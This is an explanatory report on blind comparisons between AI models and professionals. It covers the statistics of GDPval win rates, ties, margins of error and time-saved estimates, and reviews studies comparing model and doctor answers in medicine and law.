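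The experts may also have known which work came from the model, because the definitions of the ratings refer to "the model completion". If so, this part of the study was not blind, and their opinion of AI could have raised or lowered the ratings. A larger problem is that nobody rated GPT-5's deliverables when they won or tied, or the professionals' work when it lost. GPT-5 could have beaten a weak human deliverable with an unusable one, so the 18% may be too low. Without ratings of the professionals' losing work, the study also can't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often than GPT-5 did.

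OpenAI has published no severity ratings for models released after GPT-5. If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were also catastrophic, that would be about one comparison in 220. But the proportion may have changed along with the number of losses. A model that has learned to format its slides and attach its files will lose fewer comparisons over minor faults, so dangerous errors could make up a larger share of its remaining losses.

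## What does a win rate mean, and what can be calculated from it?

GDPval's graders can declare a tie, so every result consists of the numbers of wins, ties and losses, but a headline usually gives only one figure. Suppose a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 50. Its win rate is 35%, and its wins plus ties come to 50%. A third convention counts each tie as half a win, as chess tournaments do, which gives 42.5%. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the same result as AI beating professionals about a third of the time or as AI matching or beating them half the time.

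### Ties and parity

The second headline sounds like equality until the professionals get the same treatment.

| Measure | Model | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 35% | 50% |
| Wins plus ties | 50% | 65% |
| Half credit for ties | 42.5% | 57.5% |

Parity means that the model wins as often as it loses. If ties count as half a win, the score is (W + T/2) / (W + T + L), which equals 50% exactly when W equals L, however many ties there are. The score without ties, W / (W + L), also equals 50% exactly when W equals L, and is 41% in the example. On the two measures that OpenAI usually publishes, 50% doesn't indicate parity unless ties are rare. At parity, wins plus ties is 50% plus half the tie rate, and the win rate is 50% minus half the tie rate.

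The conference poster for *GDPval* mentions a "50% parity line" and, in the same sentence, gives the top model's score as roughly 74% wins plus ties. A 50% line is too low for a score that includes ties. Graders tied GPT-5.2 Thinking with the professional in 21.1% of comparisons, and at that tie rate a model wins as often as it loses when its wins plus ties reach 60.6%. The top model had passed parity anyway, because it won 60% outright. The default chart from Epoch AI shows outright wins, and a 50% line is too high for that measure when there are ties. GPT-5.2 Thinking won 50% of its comparisons outright and lost only 29.1%, so it was already past parity.

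OpenAI's "no ties" figures are close to those obtained by counting each tie as half a win. They can't come from dropping the ties, because that would give GPT-5.2 Thinking 63.1% instead of the published 61.0%. OpenAI may have made graders choose a side. If so, graders who would otherwise have called a tie picked the model about 53% of the time, which suggests that they saw the two pieces of work as about equal and weren't using ties as a polite way to mark the model down.

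For the 2026 models, only the combined rate of wins and ties is available, but that is enough to settle whether the best of them have reached parity with professionals. OpenAI reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, so the model lost 15.1% of its comparisons. It would be behind the professionals only if it won fewer than 15.1%, which would require about 70% to be ties, more than three times the highest tie rate OpenAI has published. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 67.3%, would be behind with a tie rate of 35%, which is well above any published rate but conceivable.

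### How precise is the figure?

Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% comes from one set of tasks, and another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. For a proportion p from n independent comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,980 comparisons, the margin of error is 2.2 points, which gives a range of 45% to 50%. But each task has nine of those comparisons, all with the same request and human deliverable. If all nine always came out the same way, there would be only 220 independent results, and the margin would be 6.6 points, for a range of 41% to 54%.

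The truth lies between them, and where depends on how alike the verdicts on one task are. Survey statisticians call this problem clustering, because it also arises when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it by replacing the real sample size with an effective one. With nine verdicts per task:

effective n = 1,980 / (1 + 8ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same task. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

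A separate experiment provides some evidence about ρ. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five models with publicly available weights on the 220 gold tasks and had an automated judge compare the results with experts' work. They ran one of the models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, more than once on each task. Counting ties as wins, its first two attempts got the same verdict on 171 tasks (77.7%). The model won or tied about 58% of the time, so two unrelated verdicts would have matched on about 51% of tasks. The excess implies a ρ of about 0.54, which gives an effective sample of roughly 370 comparisons and a margin of error of 5 points.

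Human graders probably disagree with one another more than a single program disagrees with itself, which would make ρ smaller. If ρ is 0.3, the margin is 4 points. A fair reading of Claude's score is therefore 47.6%, give or take 4 or 5 points. That range could still be too narrow if a few people graded most of an occupation's tasks, because their tastes would link the verdicts across tasks as well as within them.

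A small gap between two models may also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points more than GPT-5.4. If OpenAI used 1,980 independent comparisons for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 points, which is more than the gap itself. Clustering widens that margin. Using the same tasks for both models narrows it, because a weak human deliverable raises both scores, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate by how much without the individual verdicts.

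Results for single occupations, with five gold tasks each, are much less certain. Zeinali and colleagues calculated intervals for groups of occupations. The law group, which contains only lawyers, had an estimate of 60%, with an interval from 20% to 100%. The estimate for production supervisors was 40%, with an interval from 0% to 80%. To calculate the intervals, they drew tasks at random from the ones they had, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score, doing this 10,000 times.

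This method, the bootstrap, can also make an estimate from a small sample look more precise than it is. For personal care and service, which covers concierges and recreation workers, the bootstrap interval is 87% to 100%. GLM 5.2 won or tied four of the five concierge tasks and all five recreation tasks. Redrawing from the five recreation successes can never produce a failure. A standard interval for nine successes out of ten is much wider, from about 55% to nearly 100%.

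### What random errors do to a win rate

Graders also make mistakes. Some get tired after the second spreadsheet, and some click the wrong box. One might expect such slips to cancel out, but they do so only when the true rate is 50%. Suppose the better deliverable really is the model's in 80 of 100 comparisons, and graders reverse a fifth of all verdicts at random. The model keeps 64 of its 80 wins and gains 4 of the professional's 20, so it appears to win 68%. If ε is the share of verdicts reversed:

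observed rate = 50% + (1 − 2ε) × (true rate − 50%)

With ε at a fifth, every distance from 50% shrinks by 40%. A true 20% appears as 32%, and a true 95% as 77%.

Grader errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%. A larger study only measures this biased rate more precisely, but taking the majority verdict of several graders on each pair reduces the bias. If three independent graders each err 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 10% of cases, and a true win rate of 80% is measured as 74%. GDPval has three graders for each deliverable but counts their verdicts separately, so its scores keep the full bias towards 50%.

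Random grading errors pull a win rate toward 50%. In *GDPval*, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. If every disagreement came from a random error, each grader would be reversing about 18% of verdicts. Correcting for this would lower Claude Opus 4.1's win rate only from 47.6% to 46%, but GPT-5's from 38.8% to 33%. The same correction is impossible for GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9%, because even a perfect model would score only 82% with that many reversals. Its graders must have made fewer. Many disagreements also aren't errors. Two concierges may want different things from a manual, and then there is no single correct verdict.

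All this applies only to random error. If graders consistently favour the better-looking document or mark down anything that reads like AI, the win rate can move in either direction and past 50%.

### What a preference leaves out

A verdict records which deliverable the grader preferred, but not by how much. Suppose one model always writes a manual as good as the concierge's, and the graders call every comparison a tie. Another model alternates between a superb manual, which wins, and one with half the steps missing, which loses. If a tie counts as half a win, both models score 50%, though few people would choose the second.

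A win rate also leaves out the cost of the worst errors. Suppose a model wins 90 of 100 comparisons, and each win is worth $50 to a firm because the work is a little clearer. The firm gains $4,500. But if one of the ten losses is a contract clause that costs the client $20,000, the firm would have done better with the professional who lost 90 times. This calculation requires the cost of each loss as well as the win rate. Experts rated how serious GPT-5's losses were, but their ratings did not include dollar amounts.

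A preference also doesn't show that either deliverable was good enough to use, which matters when someone puts a value on the result. Zeinali and colleagues assign a win or a tie the full value of the expert's time and a loss no value. They call this rule conservative because a losing deliverable may still be of some use. It is less conservative about wins and ties, because an unusable AI deliverable gets full value if the expert's was no better.

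### From a win rate to hours saved

Patwardhan and colleagues went a step further and turned the win rate into an estimate of time saved. They imagine a professional who gives the task to a model, reviews the result, keeps it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the job by hand. The estimate needs four quantities:

- H, the time the professional takes without the model, which averaged 404 minutes;
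- M, the time the model takes;
- R, the time the professional spends reviewing, which averaged 109 minutes;
- w, the chance that the model's work is good enough, for which the researchers use its win rate.

The professional always waits for the model and always reviews. With probability 1 − w the work fails and the whole job still has to be done. The expected time is therefore:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

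The speed-up is H / T. The researchers report that GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals when they simply divided H by M, so M must have been about 4.5 minutes. Its w was 39%:

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

404 / 360 = 1.12

A model that works 90 times as fast as a person thus makes the person 1.12 times as fast, saving 44 minutes in nearly seven hours. A sampling error of 4 or 5 points in w, in either direction, would put the speedup anywhere from about 1.06 to 1.19.

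The professional breaks even when the time saved by good work equals the time spent waiting and reviewing, or wH = M + R. With GPT-5's figures, this happens when w is 113.5 / 404, or 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, was well below that, and the researchers estimate that using it would have slowed professionals to 0.87 times their normal speed. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, roughly broke even.

The same calculation applies to cost. The average task cost $361 in professional time. Trying GPT-5 cost under a dollar for the model and $86 for a professional's review, so almost all of the cost of trying it was the review. Using the model this way reduces the cost of the job by a factor of 1.18.

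#### Does w count ties?

The paper defines w as outright wins, but the 39.0% it uses for GPT-5 almost certainly includes ties. Counting ties is right for this calculation, because a professional has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own. Counting only outright wins (35.5%) would lower the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.08. The choice makes little difference for GPT-5, which rarely tied, but a large one for later models.

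#### The estimate for newer models

A current estimate needs a current w, and the highest score OpenAI has published is GPT-5.5's 84.9%. Artificial Analysis rates newer models only against other models, so its ratings can't be used as w. There is no published M for GPT-5.5. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 Thinking worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals, so it would take up to 37 minutes on a task that takes them 404. It is therefore safest to calculate with both the old M and the 37-minute figure, with H and R unchanged.

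| Score used for w | w | Speed-up if M is 4.5 minutes | Speed-up if M is 37 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, wins plus ties | 39.0% | 1.12 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, outright wins | 49.8% | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins plus ties | 70.9% | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.5, wins plus ties | 84.9% | 2.32 | 1.95 |
| A model that never loses | 100% | 3.56 | 2.77 |

By these figures, a professional using GPT-5.5 works about twice as fast. If GPT-5.2 Thinking takes 37 minutes, it saves 14% of the professional's time when ties count as losses for the model and 35% when they count as wins.

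The last row shows that even a model that never loses can't make the work four times as fast, because the professional still spends 109 minutes checking it. Once w is high, a better model saves little more time, and most of the remaining gain would have to come from shorter reviews.

### How well the estimate holds up

Patwardhan and colleagues measured R by timing graders on their first look at a task, when they had to learn the request from scratch and study at least two deliverables. Someone checking a model's work on their own project already knows the request and has only one deliverable to read. If that halved the review time, GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.32. But the graders also had the professional's version for comparison, which makes a missing step easy to notice, and a professional working alone would not have one.

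The estimate also depends on the review catching every fault. Suppose the professional misses a share s of the faulty deliverables, and each miss later costs D minutes of somebody's time. Then:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × [ (1 − s)H + sD ]

If D is zero, careless checking makes a professional look faster. Someone who accepts a fifth of GPT-5's faulty work appears to be 1.30 times as fast instead of 1.12, because each missed error saves a day's rework. In reality, D can be very large. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes a task, so if one serious error is missed in every fifty tasks, the saving is gone once that error takes 37 hours to put right.

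Counting every loss as a job to redo from the beginning underrates the model. Experts rated many of GPT-5's losing deliverables usable, and a draft with one wrong formula takes at most an hour to repair. If repairs took half as long as the original job, the speed-up would be 1.71, and the professional would save time even with a model that never won. A professional who accepted any usable work, even if an expert would have done it better, would have rejected about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables instead of 61%, for a speed-up of about 2.2. But repairing a draft can also take longer than starting again.

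The calculation also leaves out two things that would favor the model. The paper points out that someone would normally review the professional's work too, and that this work might be no good. Adding a 109-minute review to everything done by hand would raise GPT-5's figure to 1.20.

A less obvious problem has the opposite effect and makes the speed-up look too large. The researchers multiplied the average loss rate by the average task length, but they also found that win rates fell as tasks got longer, so losses are concentrated in the jobs that take longest to redo. For example, a model might win 60% of the time on a 100-minute task and 18% of the time on a 708-minute task. The averages are 404 minutes and 39%, as for GPT-5, but the expected rework is 310 minutes instead of 246, and the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 0.95. The real pattern is surely less extreme, and only the task-by-task figures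 would show how much of the saving it removes. A sensible professional would also respond by giving the model the shorter jobs.

The same flaw is worse in the researchers' second scenario, in which the professional keeps asking the model to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability w, the professional needs 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, or a speed-up of 1.39. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. In the experiment with GLM 5.2, the model succeeded on 58% of tasks overall, but if its first and second attempts had similar success rates, a second attempt succeeded on only about a quarter of the tasks that the first had failed. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their method understates the speed-up, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Both effects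 are plausible, and they could well offset the model's tendency to fail again.

Timing people who use AI avoids most of these assumptions. Zeinali and colleagues had experts do GDPval tasks either alone or with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. The times for experts with AI include writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting. On average, weighted by each occupation's place in the economy, they took about 23% less time than experts working alone, a speed-up of 1.3. Using OpenAI's score of 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, the formula would predict a time saving of 44% to 52%, depending on M.

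The comparison is loose because different people did the two versions, some of them had the weaker Claude model, and OpenAI didn't test Claude in a chat window. Still, the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if review and repair take more of a professional's time than the formula allows for.

The experts may also have spent some of the time they saved on improving their work, which a formula that counts only minutes would leave out. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted versions only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. However, an automated judge made those decisions, and it may have been biased toward AI-assisted writing.

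## Whose answers do clinicians prefer, the model's or the doctor's?

When clinicians compare written answers without knowing who wrote them, they usually prefer the model's. This was already true in 2023, more than two years before OpenAI announced GDPval. But doctors have done better in some studies, and in a 2026 trial with real patients the results were close, with the doctors better on two measures. The results depend largely on where the questions came from, how much effort the doctors put into their answers, and whether the graders were rating accuracy, completeness, empathy or possible harm.

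### Answers to strangers online

US privacy law kept researchers from putting patients' private messages into ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022, so the best-known early study used questions posted publicly. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe medical problems and volunteers reply. Each question already had a reply from a doctor whose credentials the moderators had checked. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh session and saved the response.

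Three health professionals from a team of five then read each question and both replies in random order. They had to pick one reply and picked ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy.

| | ChatGPT | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Average quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
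| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The published range for the preference is 75.0% to 81.8%. The real uncertainty is larger because the verdicts are clustered, but even if they counted as only 195 independent verdicts, the range would be about 73% to 84%, so chance doesn't explain this result.

Length may explain part of the preference for ChatGPT. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at questions where the doctor's reply was longer than the median, the preference fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter of doctors' replies it fell to 62.0%. Graders in other fields also tend to reward length, but these figures don't isolate its effect, because a doctor who writes more has probably also thought more about the question.

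In one of the published examples, however, two of the three graders preferred the doctor's reply. The patient had been coughing for three or four weeks and was losing sleep. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier, over-the-counter medicine and a visit to a health care provider. The doctor's reply was much shorter but included a possible cause that fitted the patient. The doctor suggested a decongestant and added that a cough that gets worse at night might be mild asthma, in which case an inhaler could help.

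All five graders also co-wrote the paper, as Ayers and colleagues acknowledge. They did not check ChatGPT's or the physicians' replies for accuracy or invented information, but one of them, the nurse practitioner Jessica Kelley, praised ChatGPT's information as "nuanced and accurate" in UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*.

Later researchers got the same result with different judges and newer models. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* describes a replication in which a large group of online participants also rated the chatbot's replies higher than the doctors' for quality and empathy. The researchers then coded the text for features that might explain the ratings. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, praise for seeking help and medical information. They also gave fewer direct orders and seemed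 less hurried.

In 2026, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* repeated the Reddit comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rating replies on ten qualities. More than 90% of ratings for Gemini were favourable on nine of the ten. GPT-5 reached that level on seven, but not on empathy, recognising uncertainty or references. Although GPT-5 is the newer model, it did significantly worse than Gemini on empathy. For the doctors' replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine of the ten qualities.

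### Answers that doctors wrote for a study

A volunteer typing 52 words to a stranger isn't doing their best work. Google's researchers avoided this problem by asking doctors to write answers for their study. Their first medical model, Med-PaLM, still did worse than the doctors. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, five people without medical training found the doctors' answers helpful in 91.1% of cases and the model's in 80.3%.

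Med-PaLM 2 did better than its predecessor, although the raters and the kind of rating were different. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared its answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 questions of the sort people type into a search engine. The physicians had no time limit, could look things up, and knew they were writing for a lay reader. Graders came from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Three of them had written answers for the earlier study, but none graded their own.

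The graders compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with the physicians' on nine criteria and preferred the model's on eight. For example, they judged that its answer reflected medical consensus better in 72.9% of comparisons. The physicians did better on the ninth, avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information. Both results may have the same cause, since an answer that includes more information has more room for both useful and useless material.

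Google had also trained the model for this format, using 64 example answers to questions from the same three collections and giving them a quarter of the weight in that stage of training. The physicians received no clinical setting and had no particular patient whose age, history or distance from a hospital might change their advice.

### When doctors did better

Buhr, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Versus Consultants*, got the opposite result with harder questions. Three consultants and the free version of ChatGPT answered 41 ear, nose and throat cases from textbooks and past German state examinations. Each consultant rated the other two consultants' answers and ChatGPT's on a scale from 1 to 6.

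| Average rating | Consultants | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Medical adequacy | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Conciseness | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Comprehensibility | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The largest gap is in conciseness. The consultants' answers had a median length of 119 characters, about one sentence, while ChatGPT's had a median of 870. In the Reddit comparison, the AI's replies were four times as long as the doctors' and were rated higher. Here, specialists rated answers to exam cases, conciseness was one of the criteria, and ChatGPT's extra length counted against it.

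The gap in medical adequacy is more serious. At least one rater called ChatGPT's answer poor or very poor in 10.6% of ratings, compared with 1.2% for the consultants. In one case, all three consultants recognised a potentially life-threatening skin abscess, but ChatGPT attributed the symptoms to an allergy.

The design favoured the doctors in other ways. The same three people wrote the human answers and did the grading. They knew that one answer to each question came from a machine, and they identified the source correctly 98.4% of the time, so they may have marked ChatGPT down because they recognised it. That bias can't explain the abscess question, which ChatGPT got wrong. The paid version, ChatGPT 4, scored only slightly higher for medical adequacy, and its answers were about 50% longer.

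Doctors also won in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of advice about drug treatment. Their median answer had 77 words and the chatbot's had 186. Three evaluators, at beginner, advanced and expert level, each recognised at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers, so this comparison was hardly blind either. Two other investigators picked out the most clinically relevant errors, but one read only the doctors' answers and the other only the chatbot's. Their selections give examples of what can go wrong but don't show which side erred more.

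Models do not always lose to doctors on specialist questions, as a study of rare lung diseases shows. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, Weber, Noll and colleagues (2025) took 103 questions from EXABO, a forum where experts in a European network for these diseases answer patients. Four physicians who had no part in the forum rated the original answers alongside answers by GPT-4 and by BioMistral 7B, a small open-source medical model. The researchers had given both models reference material on the diseases.

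| Average rating, 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | BioMistral 7B | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.24 | 3.25 | 3.70 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.38 | 3.64 | 4.02 |
| Relevance | 4.22 | 3.38 | 3.72 |
| Empathy | 3.57 | 2.84 | 2.98 |

Weber and colleagues blinded their graders unusually carefully. They didn't tell them that AI was involved or what the study was for, and they removed names, titles and apologies for late replies from the doctors' answers. The graders also never saw two answers to the same question side by side, so a long answer couldn't make a short one look worse. They still rated GPT-4 higher on both correctness and empathy. This is stronger evidence than the Reddit study, but it comes from only four graders because three of the seven physicians invited didn't finish.

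The physicians beat BioMistral, so the result of comparing AI with doctors depended on the model, even within one study. Weber and colleagues also cite a comparison on 239 questions about autism, in Chinese, in which physicians scored highest for relevance, accuracy and usefulness, but ChatGPT's answers showed more empathy.

### From single answers to consultations

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to take a patient's history in conversation and then propose diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues tested it in the style of a practical medical examination. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios. For each scenario, they held one text chat with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. The actors rated the conversations,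 and three specialists per scenario rated the conversations, diagnoses and plans.

The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 points, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was also more accurate. AMIE always named ten possibilities, while the doctors averaged about five. The longer list would help AMIE if any match counted, but its first choice was also right more often.

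To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. An automated judge rated these diagnoses about as accurate as those from AMIE's own conversations, and more accurate than those the doctors had made from the same transcripts. This suggests that the doctors asked questions about as well as AMIE did, but drew less from the answers or wrote down less of what they concluded.

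Tu and colleagues warn that the study doesn't represent normal practice, because the doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat. Doctors can hear breathlessness over the telephone and press on an abdomen in a clinic. Text chat suits the model, which can work only in text. A later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, kept the same format but had AMIE and 21 primary care doctors manage 100 scenarios over several visits.

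#### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients, rather than actors, at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched in case the conversation became unsafe. The patients then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as usual. Ninety-eight completed both steps.

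Eight internists, three per case, later graded AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses and their plans for tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers cut the two lists to the same length, because AMIE's tended to be longer, and used a language model to put both plans into the same template. There was no statistically significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

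AMIE's large lead over doctors in the simulations had disappeared. It is hard to say why, because several things had changed at once. The clinicians were working in their normal way and could examine the patient and order tests. The graders could no longer reward AMIE for a longer list.

The clinicians also received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses before the appointment, although in 27% of the surveys they returned, they said they had had no chance to read them. Access to this material may have improved their diagnoses. They did better than AMIE on the plans for managing the illness, the only part of AMIE's work they were not shown.

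Three internists later reviewed the patients' charts to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE's full list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often depended on the judgement of the clinician at the appointment, who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases, possibly because its list had influenced the diagnosis it was scored against.

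### When doctors start from the model's answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, scores medical answers against rubrics instead of asking graders which answer they prefer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 does the scoring, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

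OpenAI also had physicians write answers, some from scratch and some by editing a model's. Physicians who worked alone scored lower than the September 2024 models, but those who edited these models' answers improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers.

OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. An answer that mentions everything also scores well on a rubric with many criteria, while a doctor may leave out unlikely possibilities on purpose. GPT-4.1 was also scoring its own work in this comparison. Doctors wrote the rubric, but none compared the two answers blind.

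The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, gave the doctors better conditions. According to OpenAI's description, as reproduced on the benchmark site Wizwand, they answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. The questions cover patient care, clinical writing and medical research. OpenAI chose them partly because they were hard for its own recent models. Difficult examples are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool of 15,079 it was drawn from, and in about a third of all examples physicians were trying to make the model fail.

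Even so, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 and the physicians 43.7, according to TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs*. The scoring deducts points for very long answers, so padding is less likely to explain the gap than in the earlier studies. But GPT-5.4 again scored its own answers as well as the physicians'. The physicians' score is also oddly low, since specialists with unlimited time earned less than half of the points that other physicians had thought an answer deserved. Either they left out much that matters, or the rubrics require more than a competent specialist would write to a colleague.

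### Other results from 2026

In the newest comparisons, models mostly do better than professionals on written knowledge. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* reports that chatbots answered patients' questions about weight-loss surgery more accurately and completely than a group of experts, and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. Of 560 chatbot answers, 426 received the top rating. The researchers deliberately chose general questions that a chatbot could be expected to answer correctly, so the result doesn't apply to a patient with complications.

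In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a medical system called Doctorina gave the reference diagnosis as its first answer more often than any of eight physicians did on the same primary care cases. Its lead ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each physician had about 30 cases, so the system got two more right than the closest doctor and 14 more than the furthest behind. A study that recruited only one of those two doctors would have reported either a near tie or a large lead.

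*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports no such gap among faculty physicians in internal medicine who assessed the kind of advice a specialist gives a colleague. They rated AI advice as highly as human advice and followed it about equally often, whatever they believed its source to be. This may reflect their attitude to the label more than the quality of the advice.

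Models did worse in a study of real messages to doctors at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire. Researchers used more than 146,000 patient portal conversations and had six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft replies. According to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), the drafts could be more empathetic than the clinicians' own messages. But the models made errors, diagnosed and recommended treatment too quickly, and left out follow-up questions that a doctor would have asked. Some participating physicians said they did not want to use the drafts.

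Physicians have also compared more recent models blind, but only with other AI tools. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the medical search tool OpenEvidence on 620 questions that physicians had asked on OpenEvidence's platform. The results can help a hospital choose between these products, but they don't show whether clinicians would prefer any of them to a doctor.

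### Can a model win while leaving out something that matters?

An overall preference combines qualities on which models and doctors perform differently. The table shows which side graders favoured on each quality, with a dash where they did not compare the two.

| Study | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy | Harm or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues, Reddit | – | – | Model | – |
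| Singhal and colleagues, Med-PaLM 2 | Mixed | Model | – | Model |
| Buhr and colleagues, ear, nose and throat | Doctors | – | – | – |
| Weber and colleagues, rare diseases (GPT-4) | Model | – | Model | – |
| Tu and colleagues, AMIE with actors | Model | Model | Model | No clear difference |
| Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE with patients | No clear difference | – | – | No clear difference |

Empathy is the model's most dependable advantage. Sarah Preum, who co-led the Dartmouth study, calls it "low hanging fruit" for AI, since a model doesn't get tired like a doctor with hundreds of messages a week. But the way an answer is written can affect how graders judge its content. Buhr and colleagues warn of this halo effect, in which fluent language makes weak advice seem sound. In the Reddit study, the doctors' replies that scored higher for empathy also tended to score higher for quality, with a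 correlation of 0.59. Some doctors may have taken more care over everything, but graders may also have given curt replies too little credit for being right.

A good average can also hide a rare, dangerous gap. ChatGPT's respectable 4.3 out of 6 for medical adequacy on the ear, nose and throat cases includes the missed abscess. Adding up points on a rubric has the same weakness. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient to go to hospital today and 5 points for each of ten smaller pieces of advice. An answer that gives all ten but never mentions the hospital scores 50, while one that tells the patient to go to hospital today and gives seven of the ten scores only 45.

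The models often left out questions that a doctor would ask. A doctor wants to know when a pain began and how bad it is before deciding what is causing it, but the Dartmouth models tended to go straight to the cause. Most of the comparisons above judge a single reply, which makes this fault hard to see. Replying "When did it start?" is the right next step, but it can seem to a grader to offer almost nothing, while a model that guesses at five causes gives the grader something to reward. AMIE's results suggest that the single-reply format partly explains the fault, because AMIE gathered information about as well as the doctors did in a conversation that allowed questions.

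Another problem with safety ratings is that the worst omissions are rare. The Boston clinic had already screened out emergencies before patients met AMIE, and the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The supervisors did speak up three times, once to correct a date and twice to fill gaps. In one case they asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and in the other they made clear when the patient should seek emergency care.

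Researchers can look for such gaps directly. HealthBench includes a test of a model's least helpful response, and OpenAI reports large improvements on it but says more work remains. In a blind comparison, graders could first write down the one thing an answer to each question must not omit, then check both answers for it before saying which they prefer.

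## What have blind comparisons found in law, science, writing and software?

Outside medicine, experts have also tended to prefer models' short written answers to those of their colleagues. Law professors chose the model's answer in about three quarters of comparisons, and scientists did so nearly as often when the model could search the literature. Models have done worse when their work has to be put to use. Reviewers rated a model's research ideas above those of human researchers, but the lead disappeared after other researchers carried out the ideas. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automated tests. In fiction, trained writers preferred human prose to an ordinary chatbot's, but they preferred the model's prose when researchers trained it on a single author's books.

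### Law professors answering students

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who all teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40: ten about particular cases or statutes, ten about legal doctrine, ten about applying the law to invented facts, and ten about policy. Each professor then answered ten questions that someone else had written. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model and had access to the casebook.

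The professors then judged pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They couldn't declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models, and preferred the model's answer to a colleague's 75.3% of the time. The lowest rate for any one professor was 56%. The professors could also flag answers as harmful to a student's learning, and did so for 12.1% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the models'.

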